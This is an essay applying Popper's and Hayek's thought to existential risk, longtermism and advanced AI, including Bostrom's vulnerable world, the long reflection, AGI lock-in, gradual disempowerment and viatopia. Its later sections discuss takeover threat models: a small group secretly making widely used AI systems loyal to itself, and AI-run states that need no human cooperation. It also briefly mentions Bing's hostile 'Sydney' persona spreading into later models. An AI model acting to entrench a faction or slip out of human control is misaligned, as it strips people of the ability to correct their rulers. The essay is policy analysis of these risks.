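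Other black balls would give governments or ordinary people, rather than murderers, an incentive to do harm. If new technology let a nuclear power destroy its rival's missiles by striking first, each side would be afraid to wait. Or millions of people might each do a little damage, as in a hypothetical version of global warming that heats the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. Preventing these disasters would require some way to make states keep their agreements.

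Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true. In a passage quoted in a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he wrote that the support it gives to the case for surveillance and global governance is "roughly proportional" to its probability. That is reasonable, but nobody can measure the probability, and officials who want more power have a motive to overstate it.

He also defined devastation as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, which is well short of extinction. More than a billion people might die in such a disaster, but billions would remain to learn from it. In this form, the vulnerable world hypothesis describes lessons that would come only after too much harm, and Popper preferred small reforms partly to avoid such lessons.

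### A pause to think

The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), proposed that once humanity is safe from catastrophe, it should think for a long time about what to do next before doing anything irreversible. Both are longtermists, who hold that improving the very distant future is a moral priority. They also helped found effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

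In Ord's plan, humanity first reaches "existential security", a condition in which its future is no longer in danger. It then takes its time to work out which future would be best, a stage he calls the long reflection, and only afterwards creates that future. He compared the first two steps to writing a constitution for humanity, and wrote that the reflection's ultimate aim was "a final answer" about the best kind of future.

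MacAskill gave experiment a larger role. Societies would try different ways of life, and people could move fairly freely between them, providing some evidence about which ways were better. International rules might stop any country from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, and settlement of other star systems would wait. For the length of the pause, Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes Ord's "centuries (or more)" and a suggestion by MacAskill of perhaps a million years.

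The long reflection is partly in keeping with Popper's thinking, because it is meant to avoid irreversible mistakes. But Ord's version ends with humanity choosing a destination, which MacAskill's later idea of viatopia avoids. Popper thought no amount of discussion could make an answer final. The reflection would amount to a single trial if people debated for 10,000 years, agreed on the wrong future and rearranged the galaxy to suit it.

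Hanson objected that such a pause would require far more power than preventing a few particular disasters. Many small choices that point the same way add up, within decades, to changes that would be enormously damaging to reverse. Nobody decided, for example, that most people in rich countries should leave farming, yet sending them back now would be ruinous. To prevent such changes for centuries, a world government would have to supervise much of ordinary life. Hanson also expected people to get used to a static world and come to admire it, so that a small group with a veto could prolong the pause forever. If ending it required twenty blocs to agree, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 12 per cent.

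A defender can answer that the reflection only has to rule out changes that no amount of effort could undo. That would take much less supervision, but it would defeat part of the purpose, because people's values would keep drifting during the debate for reasons unrelated to the arguments.

Another critic, from within effective altruism, doubts that people would think well during a pause. The critic argues that engineers and traders find out when they are wrong, because bridges fall and customers leave, and that the careful habits they acquire also help in moral argument. The critic expects that without growth or competition, ideas would spread because they are pleasant to believe or useful for shaming rivals. People who could gain only at one another's expense would use moral arguments against each other. One example given is Japan, which largely shut out foreigners from the 1630s to the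 1850s and, according to the critic, made no great advance in that time.

Japan is a poor example. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a breast tumour under general anaesthesia, 42 years before the famous demonstration of ether in Boston. Surgeons elsewhere did not learn of it because Japan was closed, which is a good argument for keeping societies in contact. The critic is right that a philosopher who is wrong about the good life may never find out. But profit and military success are poor tests of morality, since slave-owning societies have often had both. The migration MacAskill wants is a better test, though the critic points out that MacAskill's limit on the power of any one country might force the most attractive countries to turn people away.

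### Popper against the longtermists

In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021), the computer scientist Vaden Masrani used Popper's argument about unpredictable discoveries against longtermism. He accused longtermists of treating trends, such as the growth of computing power, as if they were laws, which is like expecting a child who is one foot tall at one and two feet tall at two to be fifty feet tall at fifty. Popper had called treating trends as laws the central mistake of historicism.

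Max Daniel, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that predicting dangerous AI was harder than predicting the climate of 2100 but not a different kind of problem. Masrani replied that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which is only half true. Physicists can calculate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but the amount people emit by 2100 depends partly on inventions that nobody can foresee. Climate scientists therefore calculate what would happen under several assumptions about emissions. Longtermists can do the same, and Popper accepted conditional forecasts of this kind.

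Masrani also called it "completely nonsensical" to predict that people will build AGI, an AI system as capable as a person at nearly all intellectual tasks, within fifty years. But if nobody can predict discoveries, as Popper argued, then nobody can rule out a dangerous one any more than they can predict it.

Masrani makes a better case against the enormous numbers in some longtermist calculations. He reproduces estimates from one paper that range from 10¹⁴ future lives, if people stay on Earth, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. Suppose a project reduces the chance of extinction by one part in 10³⁰. On the larger estimate, it would save an expected 10¹⁵ lives, more than 100,000 times the present population. That would justify imposing almost any suffering today to carry out the project, though nobody could find out whether it had reduced the risk. Popper's ban on sacrificing one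 generation for later ones rules out this kind of reasoning.

Most of the case for preventing extinction does not depend on such numbers. A 1 per cent chance that everyone dies means about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, who have an ordinary interest in avoiding it. In the passage Masrani quotes, Ord wrote "The rest can wait" about choosing an ideal future. Masrani also reads too much into the phrase when he takes it as permission to ignore present suffering.

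Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objected that MacAskill and his movement had claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. He observed that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values resulted from conquest. MacAskill compared the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, an age of competing philosophies, and Schliesser pointed out that this age is also known as the Warring States period. Schliesser concluded that anyone who values such diversity should study the institutions that prevent empire.

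Writing a book imposes nothing on anyone, so the charge is more serious against people who would enforce their plans. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that respect for national sovereignty was no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. If a country insisted on developing a technology that would probably destroy everyone, and persuasion failed, he would let other countries attack it preemptively. He wanted them to use no more force than necessary, and perhaps to compensate its people. But the attackers would be acting on their own forecast, and Bostrom did not think they could wait to see whether it was right.

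The Warring States are an awkward model for Schliesser too. Rival states give people alternatives, but they also fight, and a war between nuclear powers could be a mistake that can't be corrected. He accepts that diversity does not require permanent war. The difficulty is finding institutions that prevent both empire and war.

### Whether faster progress is safer

The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper's theory of knowledge, sees more danger in slowing down. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that with the right knowledge, people can solve any problem that the laws of nature allow them to solve. They cannot prepare specifically for dangers they have not foreseen, but they can become richer and better informed, which makes them more able to respond. A society that stopped advancing for the sake of safety would face the next asteroid or plague with only the tools it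 already had.

The survival arithmetic partly supports Deutsch. Suppose the first trial carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and people learn enough from each trial to make the next one 5 per cent less risky than the last. The risks add up to no more than 20 per cent however many trials follow, and the chance of surviving them all is about 82 per cent. If the risk stays constant, however small, the chance of surviving forever is zero.

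But new knowledge can also increase the risk. If each trial made the next one 5 per cent more dangerous, the chance of survival would fall below one half at the 31st trial instead of the 69th. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) uses the term "recipes for ruin" for cheap, simple methods by which a few people could cause a catastrophe. He points out that whether a method counts as a recipe for ruin depends partly on what else people have. A virus that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is immune.

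The order in which people invent things therefore matters. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a profitable technology from being developed, but that people could try to develop defences such as vaccines and sensors before the weapons they guard against, an approach he called differential technological development. He also counted a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential disaster. He and Deutsch therefore both want progress, and differ mainly over how far anyone can choose its order.

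Researchers can often tell a vaccine from a weapon in advance, but not always. Around the turn of the century, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones.

### Is preventing catastrophe piecemeal?

Human extinction is a definite evil in Popper's sense, since people can oppose it without agreeing about the good life. He counted war among such evils, and wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that "a systematic fight against suffering and injustice and war" would win wider support than the pursuit of an ideal. He thought that peace between countries, like peace between citizens, required institutions with force behind them. In 1992, he told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that the democracies must not shrink from waging war for peace.

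So Popper could have supported international action against a catastrophe. But to be piecemeal, a measure must both target a definite evil and leave people able to see what it does, object to it and reverse it. Several of Bostrom's proposals meet this standard. In 2002 he suggested more money for tracking asteroids and outside review of hazardous physics experiments. In 2019 he suggested background checks for staff in some biological laboratories. He also suggested that only a few closely monitored companies be able to buy DNA synthesis machines, which they would use to make DNA to order. A government can adopt any of these separately and drop it if it does no good.

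It is hard to tell whether such measures work, because most years would pass without a catastrophe anyway. But people can test a defence before they need it. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that was no threat to Earth. NASA had defined success as changing the asteroid's orbital period by at least 73 seconds, and the crash shortened it by about 32 minutes. Health officials can rehearse for an epidemic, and inspectors can try to order dangerous DNA to see whether a company refuses.

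Surveillance of the whole world would not be piecemeal, even if its only purpose was to stop mass murder. It would give enormous power to the people who ran it, and anyone who wanted to abolish it would have to organise while being watched. The people running it could also credit it with every year that passed without a disaster, so critics could never show that it was unnecessary.

There might still be a weapon that smaller measures could not contain. Nielsen quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether humanity could survive technology. Von Neumann saw no safeguard except "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Popper's method is suited to small decisions, but it depends on people correcting the many that turn out to be wrong. If a single person could release a virus that killed nearly everyone, one wrong decision might be impossible to correct. A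 government that believed it faced such a weapon could set an end date for its emergency powers and let courts inspect how its police used them. Those safeguards would work only if the police could not ignore the courts.

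## How AI could end error correction, by central control or by competition, 2022 to 2026

A court cannot force the police to obey it. It depends on officers who accept its rulings, and on soldiers, clerks and taxpayers who might stop cooperating with a government that ignored those rulings. Even a coup needs such people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow and planned to storm the Russian parliament building, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

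Advanced AI might let rulers do without this cooperation. Somebody could then impose on the whole world a goal that nobody could change. Or, without anyone planning it, competing companies and states might replace people with machines until those companies and states had little reason to serve people.

### Goals that outlast their authors

Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, his successors wanted something else, his subordinates rebelled or a foreign power defeated him. China's leaders could tolerate household farming after 1978 partly because Mao had died two years earlier. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI could remove these ways that dictatorships end. The result would be lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody could change for a very long time.

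A government that wanted this would have to preserve its goals exactly, which computers do well. Suppose it keeps three copies of its founding document, and each binary digit in each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a given year. Once a year, a machine compares the copies and resets every digit to the majority value. It gets a digit wrong only if that digit flips in at least two copies in the same year, which has a chance of about 3 in a million. With fifteen copies, the digit must flip in at least eight, and the chance is about 6 in a billion trillion. A document of a billion digits would then have a better than 99.999 per cent chance of lasting a million years without a mistake. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the government would have to store them far apart.

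Someone also has to apply the goals, and human officials reinterpret the goals they inherit. A government run by AI could replace each official with an exact copy of the original and have other copies check that official's decisions. AI systems would also do the work of police officers, soldiers and engineers, so the government could survive even if every human refused to help it.

Finnveden and his co-authors concluded that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They did not claim that this was likely.

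Engineers use "error correction" to mean repairing flipped digits, which restores the original goal, whereas Popper wanted people to be able to find out that the original goal was a mistake. He judged governments by whether citizens can remove them without bloodshed. Citizens could not remove a locked-in government even by force, because strikes would not stop the factories and the police would not change sides. If its AI systems reported honestly, the government would learn that people were miserable much sooner than Mao did, but it would treat their misery as an error only if it conflicted with the stored goals.

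Popper and Hayek could assume that even the worst regime would fall eventually. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average. If AI cut that yearly chance to one in a million, the average would be a million years, and a mistake in the regime's goals would do harm for 20,000 times as long. This is a good reason to preserve the ability to change course. Someone who is fairly sure of a goal might accept the risk of being wrong for 50 years, but would need far more confidence to accept it for a million. Waiting does little harm by comparison, unless it is itself dangerous, as Bostrom feared.

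AI could also preserve a narrow rule, such as a ban on anyone seizing permanent power. It would resemble Hayek's constitution because it would leave people free to choose their own purposes, but any mistake in drafting the rule would be permanent too.

### Doubts about lock-in

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". His only support was some informal notes by Riedel, and Hanson had criticised him on the point in his blog. The 2022 paper gave a much fuller argument, though it concerns machines that nobody has built.

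Popper's argument that no one can predict future discoveries gives another reason to doubt that a lock-in would last. A government cannot know which inventions its opponents might one day use, or what its goals will require in circumstances its founders never imagined. However, it would not need to foresee every invention if it controlled all the laboratories or stopped research. A lock-in would therefore be less secure if it allowed progress.

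Somebody would also have to gain enough power to begin. *Here Are The Pathways*, a survey of routes to permanent totalitarian rule, describes how a small group might stage a coup with AI. The group could secretly make widely used systems loyal to itself, or command systems that were openly loyal to it. *Here Are The Pathways* calls this threat convincing but notes that researchers have done little empirical work on it. It also lists the danger that engineers will succeed in making AI pursue bad values. Much safety research aims to make AI systems do what their operators want, and that research would also help a future dictator.

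### An economy that can do without people

People could also lose control without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these systems could not run without human labour and thought. People can influence the systems deliberately by voting and shopping, but being needed has also protected them. That protection is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

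In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies pay people because they need workers, and people spend the money on things they want, so companies make those things. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would shrink as a share of the economy, and ordinary buyers would have less influence over what companies make.

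States have a similar need for taxpayers. Suppose a government raises 100 billion crowns a year, 80 billion of it from people's wages and spending. If it crushes a protest movement and people work a tenth less as a result, it loses 8 billion. If AI companies pay 95 of the 100 billion, the same crackdown costs it only half a billion. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government with automated police would also no longer have officers who might refuse an order.

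Culture has depended on people to hold ideas and pass them on. A belief that ruined its holders tended to die out with them, by the kind of group selection that Hayek relied on. AI systems can now write, select and spread ideas themselves. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat met a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. They posted their conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models can easily reproduce it.

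Competition discourages keeping people in charge. A company that waits for human approval may lose business to one that does not, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals. Attempts to solve the problem in one area can also make it worse in another. For example, if people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

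In the mild version that Kulveit and colleagues consider, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less influence. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they cannot afford to live. Bostrom worried in 2004 that competition might produce a rich society with nobody conscious in it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how companies and governments could move in that direction through ordinary decisions about whom to hire and what to buy.

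### Whose purposes the market serves

Hayek argued that a market lets each participant pursue his own purposes using what others know. This is a reason to value markets only if the participants are people or act for people. Hayek hardly needed to defend that premise in 1945, when nobody could run a mine or a cannery without people.

In the tin example, the price rose to 65 crowns after a mine flooded. Suppose AI-run companies then start buying tin to solder computers, which they rent to other AI-run companies, and the price rises to 100. The solder maker, who valued a kilo at 90 crowns, stops buying, and the people who used its solder do without. Prices still coordinate buyers as Hayek described, but the tin is now used for work that may benefit no person.

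Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café managers lose bargaining power in much the same way once headquarters no longer needs what they know. Hayek's standard is the prospects of a person chosen at random. An economy could grow enormously and still do badly by that standard if most of the growth served purposes that no person held.

A follower of Hayek can reply that somebody owns the AI companies and will spend the profits, so the tin would still indirectly serve human purposes. Whether this reply succeeds depends on who the owners are and whether ownership gives them any real control.

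### Owners and advisers

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic expects AI-run companies to return most of their gains to shareholders, as companies do now. The critic doubts that all humans would lose out. If people were starving while their country built gold statues to AI gods, the critic asks, what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to end the starvation? The critic thinks it more likely that a few people would become extremely powerful.

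One of the paper's authors replied that he has little idea what his shares are doing, and that many chief executives barely understand their companies. Formal rights can indeed outlast real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how the government spends it. Yet British monarchs lost their power to other people, over centuries that included a civil war and an execution, so this history does not show that owners would let machines take over without resisting.

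The critic makes a good case against the claim that everyone would lose control, but gives people who own no shares little reason to think they would keep it. A small group of owners with obedient machines could also cause the kind of lock-in that Finnveden and his co-authors described.

Critics also expect people to have loyal AI advisers, who would warn them of any disaster they foresaw so that people could agree to prevent it. In a comment on Mowshowitz's review, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors answered that even perfectly loyal advisers might fail to solve problems that require everyone to act together. His example was an arms race between small states with brilliant AI diplomats, who might negotiate a settlement or might race to make threats they could not take back. He was unsure, and thought the answer depended on whether such problems become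 easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter.

Better advice would probably help where people mainly lack information, and the Montreal Protocol shows that governments can sometimes reach an agreement and check that others comply. But in an arms race, each government may already know that everyone would be better off stopping.

Another commenter in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that some people want to keep their beliefs and avoid unpleasant questions. An adviser that gives these people what they want won't warn them. If it instead overrides their wishes to make them wiser, it is deliberately changing their minds to fit its builder's idea of wisdom.

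People who ignore good advice might lose influence without losing everything. A commenter applied an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to this case. In the argument, hostile AI systems start with 1 per cent of the world's resources and people with 99. If the AI systems spend everything on shaping the future and people spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI systems account for about 9 per cent of the spending (1 of every 10.9 units). That exceeds their share of resources by far but leaves people with most of the influence. The argument assumes that people keep their property. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because states enforce property rights and might stop needing people.

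### Who would notice

The critical essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to well-behaved AI could be a very good outcome, since people are often selfish and incompetent. It also suggests that people could respond to gradual problems as they appeared, whereas a coup might leave no time. It puts the risk from gradual disempowerment at about a tenth of the risk from an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. A commenter on the original paper gave a probability of about 40 per cent, but for a broader outcome that included extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. Both figures are personal guesses.

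The suggestion that people could respond to problems as they appeared is close to Popper's method, but it works only if people notice the problems in time. They might not, because the early signs could be good. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Crime might also fall and public services improve. A voter who judged the government by her income and safety would see nothing wrong until she had lost much of her power to respond.

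She could notice sooner by watching different figures. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national output and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. But someone would have to persuade voters to worry about these figures while most voters were getting richer.

Gradual disempowerment could formally pass Popper's test, because voters could still dismiss their ministers peacefully. But the new ministers would face the same foreign rivals, depend on the same companies for revenue and perhaps consult the same AI systems about what the law is. Popper's test works when bad results come from bad rulers, but here they come from competition, which a change of government in one country would not end.

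Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes all the known remedies as horrible, especially for anyone who rejects every collective method of steering the future. Hayek was less extreme. He accepted general rules and direct regulation where markets did not account for a harm. A tax on AI profits or a limit on what AI systems may own could be such a rule. Getting rival countries to adopt it together would be harder.

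### Resistance

Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that they leave out how people would fight back and slow the process down. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites attacked textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects those who depend on the AI industry to form one political bloc and those it has displaced to form another.

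He also doubts that disempowerment would be worldwide. The European Union's protections for workers might soften the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. But a region that protected its people by using less AI might grow poorer and weaker than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues had already warned that the most powerful countries might be those whose citizens had the least influence.

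The screenwriters won limits on AI because the studios still needed their scripts. A strike by people no employer needs would achieve much less. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues think automated security forces could predict and suppress unrest.

Jedlička's better argument is that very advanced AI might disrupt society before it arrives. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of such AI. People who expect to lose their bargaining power can strike, vote and pass laws while they still have it. They may not use that power well, since Jedlička expects serious conflict as well as useful reform.

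### Too few cultures to learn from

Hanson thinks the process by which societies find good customs is already failing, even without AI. In *Our Big Oops*, he attributes humanity's success to natural selection among ways of life. Such selection works only if cultures vary enough, and bad ones face enough pressure, to keep up with changing conditions and drifting customs. Three hundred years ago, he writes, there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and war often tested them. Conditions changed slowly, with the population doubling about once in a thousand years.

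Biologists estimate how fast selection changes a trait by multiplying its inherited variation by the strength of selection. Applied to customs, this means that even strong selection improves nothing among cultures that are all alike. As an invented example, suppose the variation in how well customs work is 4 and the strength of selection is 0.5, so selection improves customs by 2 points per generation. If drift and changing conditions make them worse by 1 point, customs still improve overall. Now suppose that variation falls to 1 and selection to 0.1, so selection improves customs by only 0.1 points. If faster change makes them worse by 3 points, the net decline is 2.9 points per generation.

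*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an outline of a talk Hanson gave in 2024, explains why he doesn't count rapid change within modern culture as a substitute for selection between whole cultures. He believes selection between cultures matters more, just as he thinks selection between species matters more than selection within them. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he regards falling birth rates as the clearest symptom of drift and attributes much cultural change to activism and competition for status.

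People can also correct a custom without selection, as doctors and governments did when they tackled pellagra without waiting for maize-eating societies to die out. This is harder when a custom's effects take generations to appear or people disagree about whether they are bad. Noticing a problem is also not enough to solve it, as China's government has found with its low birth rate. Even so, low birth rates alone are not enough to support Hanson's argument, because they could also result from people freely choosing smaller families and being content with them.

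A locked-in world government could leave Hanson's process with nothing to select from, especially if that government imposed one way of life. Competition among AI-run companies and states could supply plenty of variety and selection, but it would help people only if it favoured ways of life that were good for them. In the past, a culture that ruined its members' lives risked losing the workers, soldiers and parents it needed to continue. If machines could take over those roles, a culture could outcompete others even while its people were dying out.

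## Proposals to guide the AI transition without a blueprint, 2024 to 2026

If nobody intervenes in AI development, competition may gradually take influence away from people. A government that intervened forcefully enough to stop this might acquire a power that nobody could take back. Several writers have therefore looked for ways to guide the arrival of advanced AI without choosing where it should lead. Others reply that nobody can or should guide it.

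### An umpire without a helmsman

The policy writer Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, objects to the question of where "we" want technology to go. In Hyperdimensional's *On Technological Destiny* (2024), he quotes Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said "We are the decisionmakers" and wanted policy to keep AI on a path that benefits Americans. Ball replies with the history of electricity. Many houses once had dark red or green walls, partly to hide the soot from kerosene lamps, and electric light made white walls practical. Factories no longer had to put the machines that used the most power next to a steam engine, which helped make the assembly line possible and changed the labour market for decades. No one voted on these changes, and the people who installed the first bulbs could not have foreseen them.

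Ball concludes that nobody steers humanity and that it has no destination. Oakeshott, who had also criticised Hayek's plan to resist planning, argued that rulers who give a society a direction turn "a private dream into a public and compulsory manner of living". Ball adopts this idea and, since people's dreams differ, wants the state to be an umpire that enforces basic rules predictably and lets no single dream win. He expects umpires to become more valuable as AI makes people's ambitions more varied.

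His umpire would let people prove one fact about their identity without revealing the rest, check open-source software for bugs, set technical standards for AI agents, and try out laws in the real world to measure their effects. These trials of new laws resemble the method Popper advocated.

Nobody chose the assembly line, as Ball says, but governments did choose to phase out CFCs, so there is sometimes a "we" that can decide about a particular problem. His argument also relies on nobody being able to take control of civilization. If AI could give a small group permanent control, people would have to work to prevent that and not assume it was impossible. Gradual disempowerment is also a difficulty for his argument, because a company that replaces its staff with machines breaks no rule, and a government that only enforced existing rules would have no reason to intervene.

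### Is the course of technology already fixed?

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, go further than Ball. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can delay the stream but not stop it from arriving. They write that, "to a first approximation", physical limits and economic incentives fix the course of civilization, and that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose now.

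Barnett and colleagues' evidence is that different people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have held back nuclear power, but think this was easy because coal and gas can replace it. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. Barnett and colleagues put full automation in the same class as nuclear weapons, because a country that refused it would quickly fall behind.

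The entrepreneur Luke Drago calls this view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. In *Technocalvinism*, a guest essay for the Cosmos Institute, he points out that people in Mexico put wheels on toys but never built carts, and that the Incas loaded llamas but never harnessed them to anything. Greek craftsmen made a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex until the fourteenth century AD. Governments also brought solar power forward by subsidising it for years before it could compete with coal.

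Drago's examples weaken the claim about order more than the claim about the final result, since wheels are common in Mexico today. He replies that a theory which allows unlimited time can never be proved wrong, and that Mechanize can dismiss any technology people gave up by saying it was never decisive. His complaint is fair unless someone says beforehand which technologies are decisive. The aluminium and telephone cases are also weak evidence, because both pairs of inventors drew on the same science and hoped to sell to similar customers. They show that one inventor could have replaced another, but not that a society with different priorities would have made the same inventions. Lists of things invented twice also leave out anything that was never invented.

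Mechanize's claim resembles what Popper called historicism, and it leaves people the same limited role. Popper quoted Marx's remark that a society that discovers the law of its own movement cannot skip any stage of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Barnett and colleagues likewise say that people can only speed up automation or wait for others to start it.

But part of their claim would survive Popper's criticism. If a technology gives whoever adopts it a large and quick advantage, has no substitute, and is within reach of many rivals, one of them will probably build it. This is the kind of conditional prediction Popper accepted, and it implies that a ban by one government will probably not stop such a technology. The claim becomes historicist when Barnett and colleagues drop the conditions and call the outcome inevitable, because people can change the conditions.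 For example, governments might agree on a treaty that lets them check on one another, or researchers might find a substitute that nobody has thought of yet.

Someone can be sure that an outcome will happen and still want it to happen sooner, so Drago is unfair to suspect that people who call a future inevitable do not believe it. Drago's examples are Marx, who wrote a pamphlet urging on a revolution that he considered certain, and Mechanize, which is hiring engineers. Barnett and colleagues say that they want cures and wealth as early as possible, but then they are also responsible for any harm that comes early. Barnett had earlier estimated a chance of about one in three that wages would fall below what people need to survive within 20 years, though he expects people to live on investments, welfare payments or charity instead.

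Mechanize concedes that people can delay a technology, and a delay may be enough to protect them. If a cheap way of making a deadly virus were due in four years and a vaccine against it in five, everyone would be exposed for a year. Delaying the virus-making method by two years would let the vaccine arrive first, even though both would still be invented.

### MacAskill's viatopia

William MacAskill, who once recommended the long reflection, proposes a more general idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He defines viatopia as an intermediate stage at which a society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody knows yet what that future is. He compares it to a teenager's education, which keeps her options open before she knows what she wants to do, and to high ground from which lost travellers can survey the land.

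MacAskill rejects utopianism because members of every generation have been confident about the perfect society, and their descendants have found their mistakes obvious. He also rejects Popper's piecemeal method of solving the most urgent problem first. That method works when problems arrive one at a time, but he expects AI more intelligent than any human to bring many huge problems at once, which people will need some way to rank. His example is the choice between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser and safer.

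About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths. If the delay lowers the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves an expected 8 million lives and is worthwhile. If it lowers the chance by only half as much, it saves an expected 4 million, which is too few to justify the delay. Popper's advice to fight avoidable suffering first doesn't settle whether to delay, because both choices prevent suffering. MacAskill has found a real gap in the piecemeal method, but viatopia doesn't fill it, because he wants both abundance and safety, and whether delay is worthwhile depends on a probability that nobody knows.

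Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the annotated version of the same essay, gives an exact definition of viatopia in a footnote. It is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", a history better than all but one in 10,000 of the ways things could go from here. If that outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a society with an even chance of either has an expected value of 50 and qualifies, while a society certain to reach 45 does not. This is a strange result for an idea that is supposed to keep options open.

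MacAskill also gives a second version of the definition, for people who doubt that value can be quantified. It requires a very high chance of a nearly best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. This version excludes the coin toss and fits the rest of his essay better. In both versions, whether a society is a viatopia depends on the odds that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would give. Voters and ministers can't consult this observer, so they could not easily discover that their society had stopped being a viatopia.

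MacAskill would guide the transition with a provisional list of things to protect. The philosopher John Rawls used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill looks for things that would similarly help a society whatever its aims. He suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and other contests in which everybody loses. He would also keep a wide range of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. He wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn.

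His wish for stability conflicts with his wish to keep options open. Institutions that are hard to overturn will hinder people who have found a fault in them as well as a would-be dictator, a defect they share with Hayek's proposed constitution.

Popper could have supported most of the list, since war and catastrophe are definite evils. The two approaches differ on measures that solve no present problem. A treaty against claiming other star systems, for example, would relieve nobody's suffering today, so a piecemeal reformer would have no reason to propose one until somebody was ready to launch, which might be too late. MacAskill's approach gives a reason to act earlier, but it also gives more scope to people who are wrong about the distant future.

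One reader of the essay made Ball's complaint about the word "we". The reader wrote that if people could agree on where to go, they would have done so already, and that hoping for a consensus is itself utopian. Another reader proposed that humanity should never stop at a final answer, because a society might settle for a future that only seemed excellent. Popper would have preferred this version. MacAskill leaves the question open, but he calls viatopia a waystation, which suggests that people will eventually leave it.

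### Markets with corrective taxes

A critic in an online discussion of viatopia thinks markets might do better than any new design. Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, competition leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. The critic would maintain those conditions by preventing any company from monopolising superintelligence and by taxing harms that prices leave out. The best future would emerge from people's choices, so they would not have to define it.

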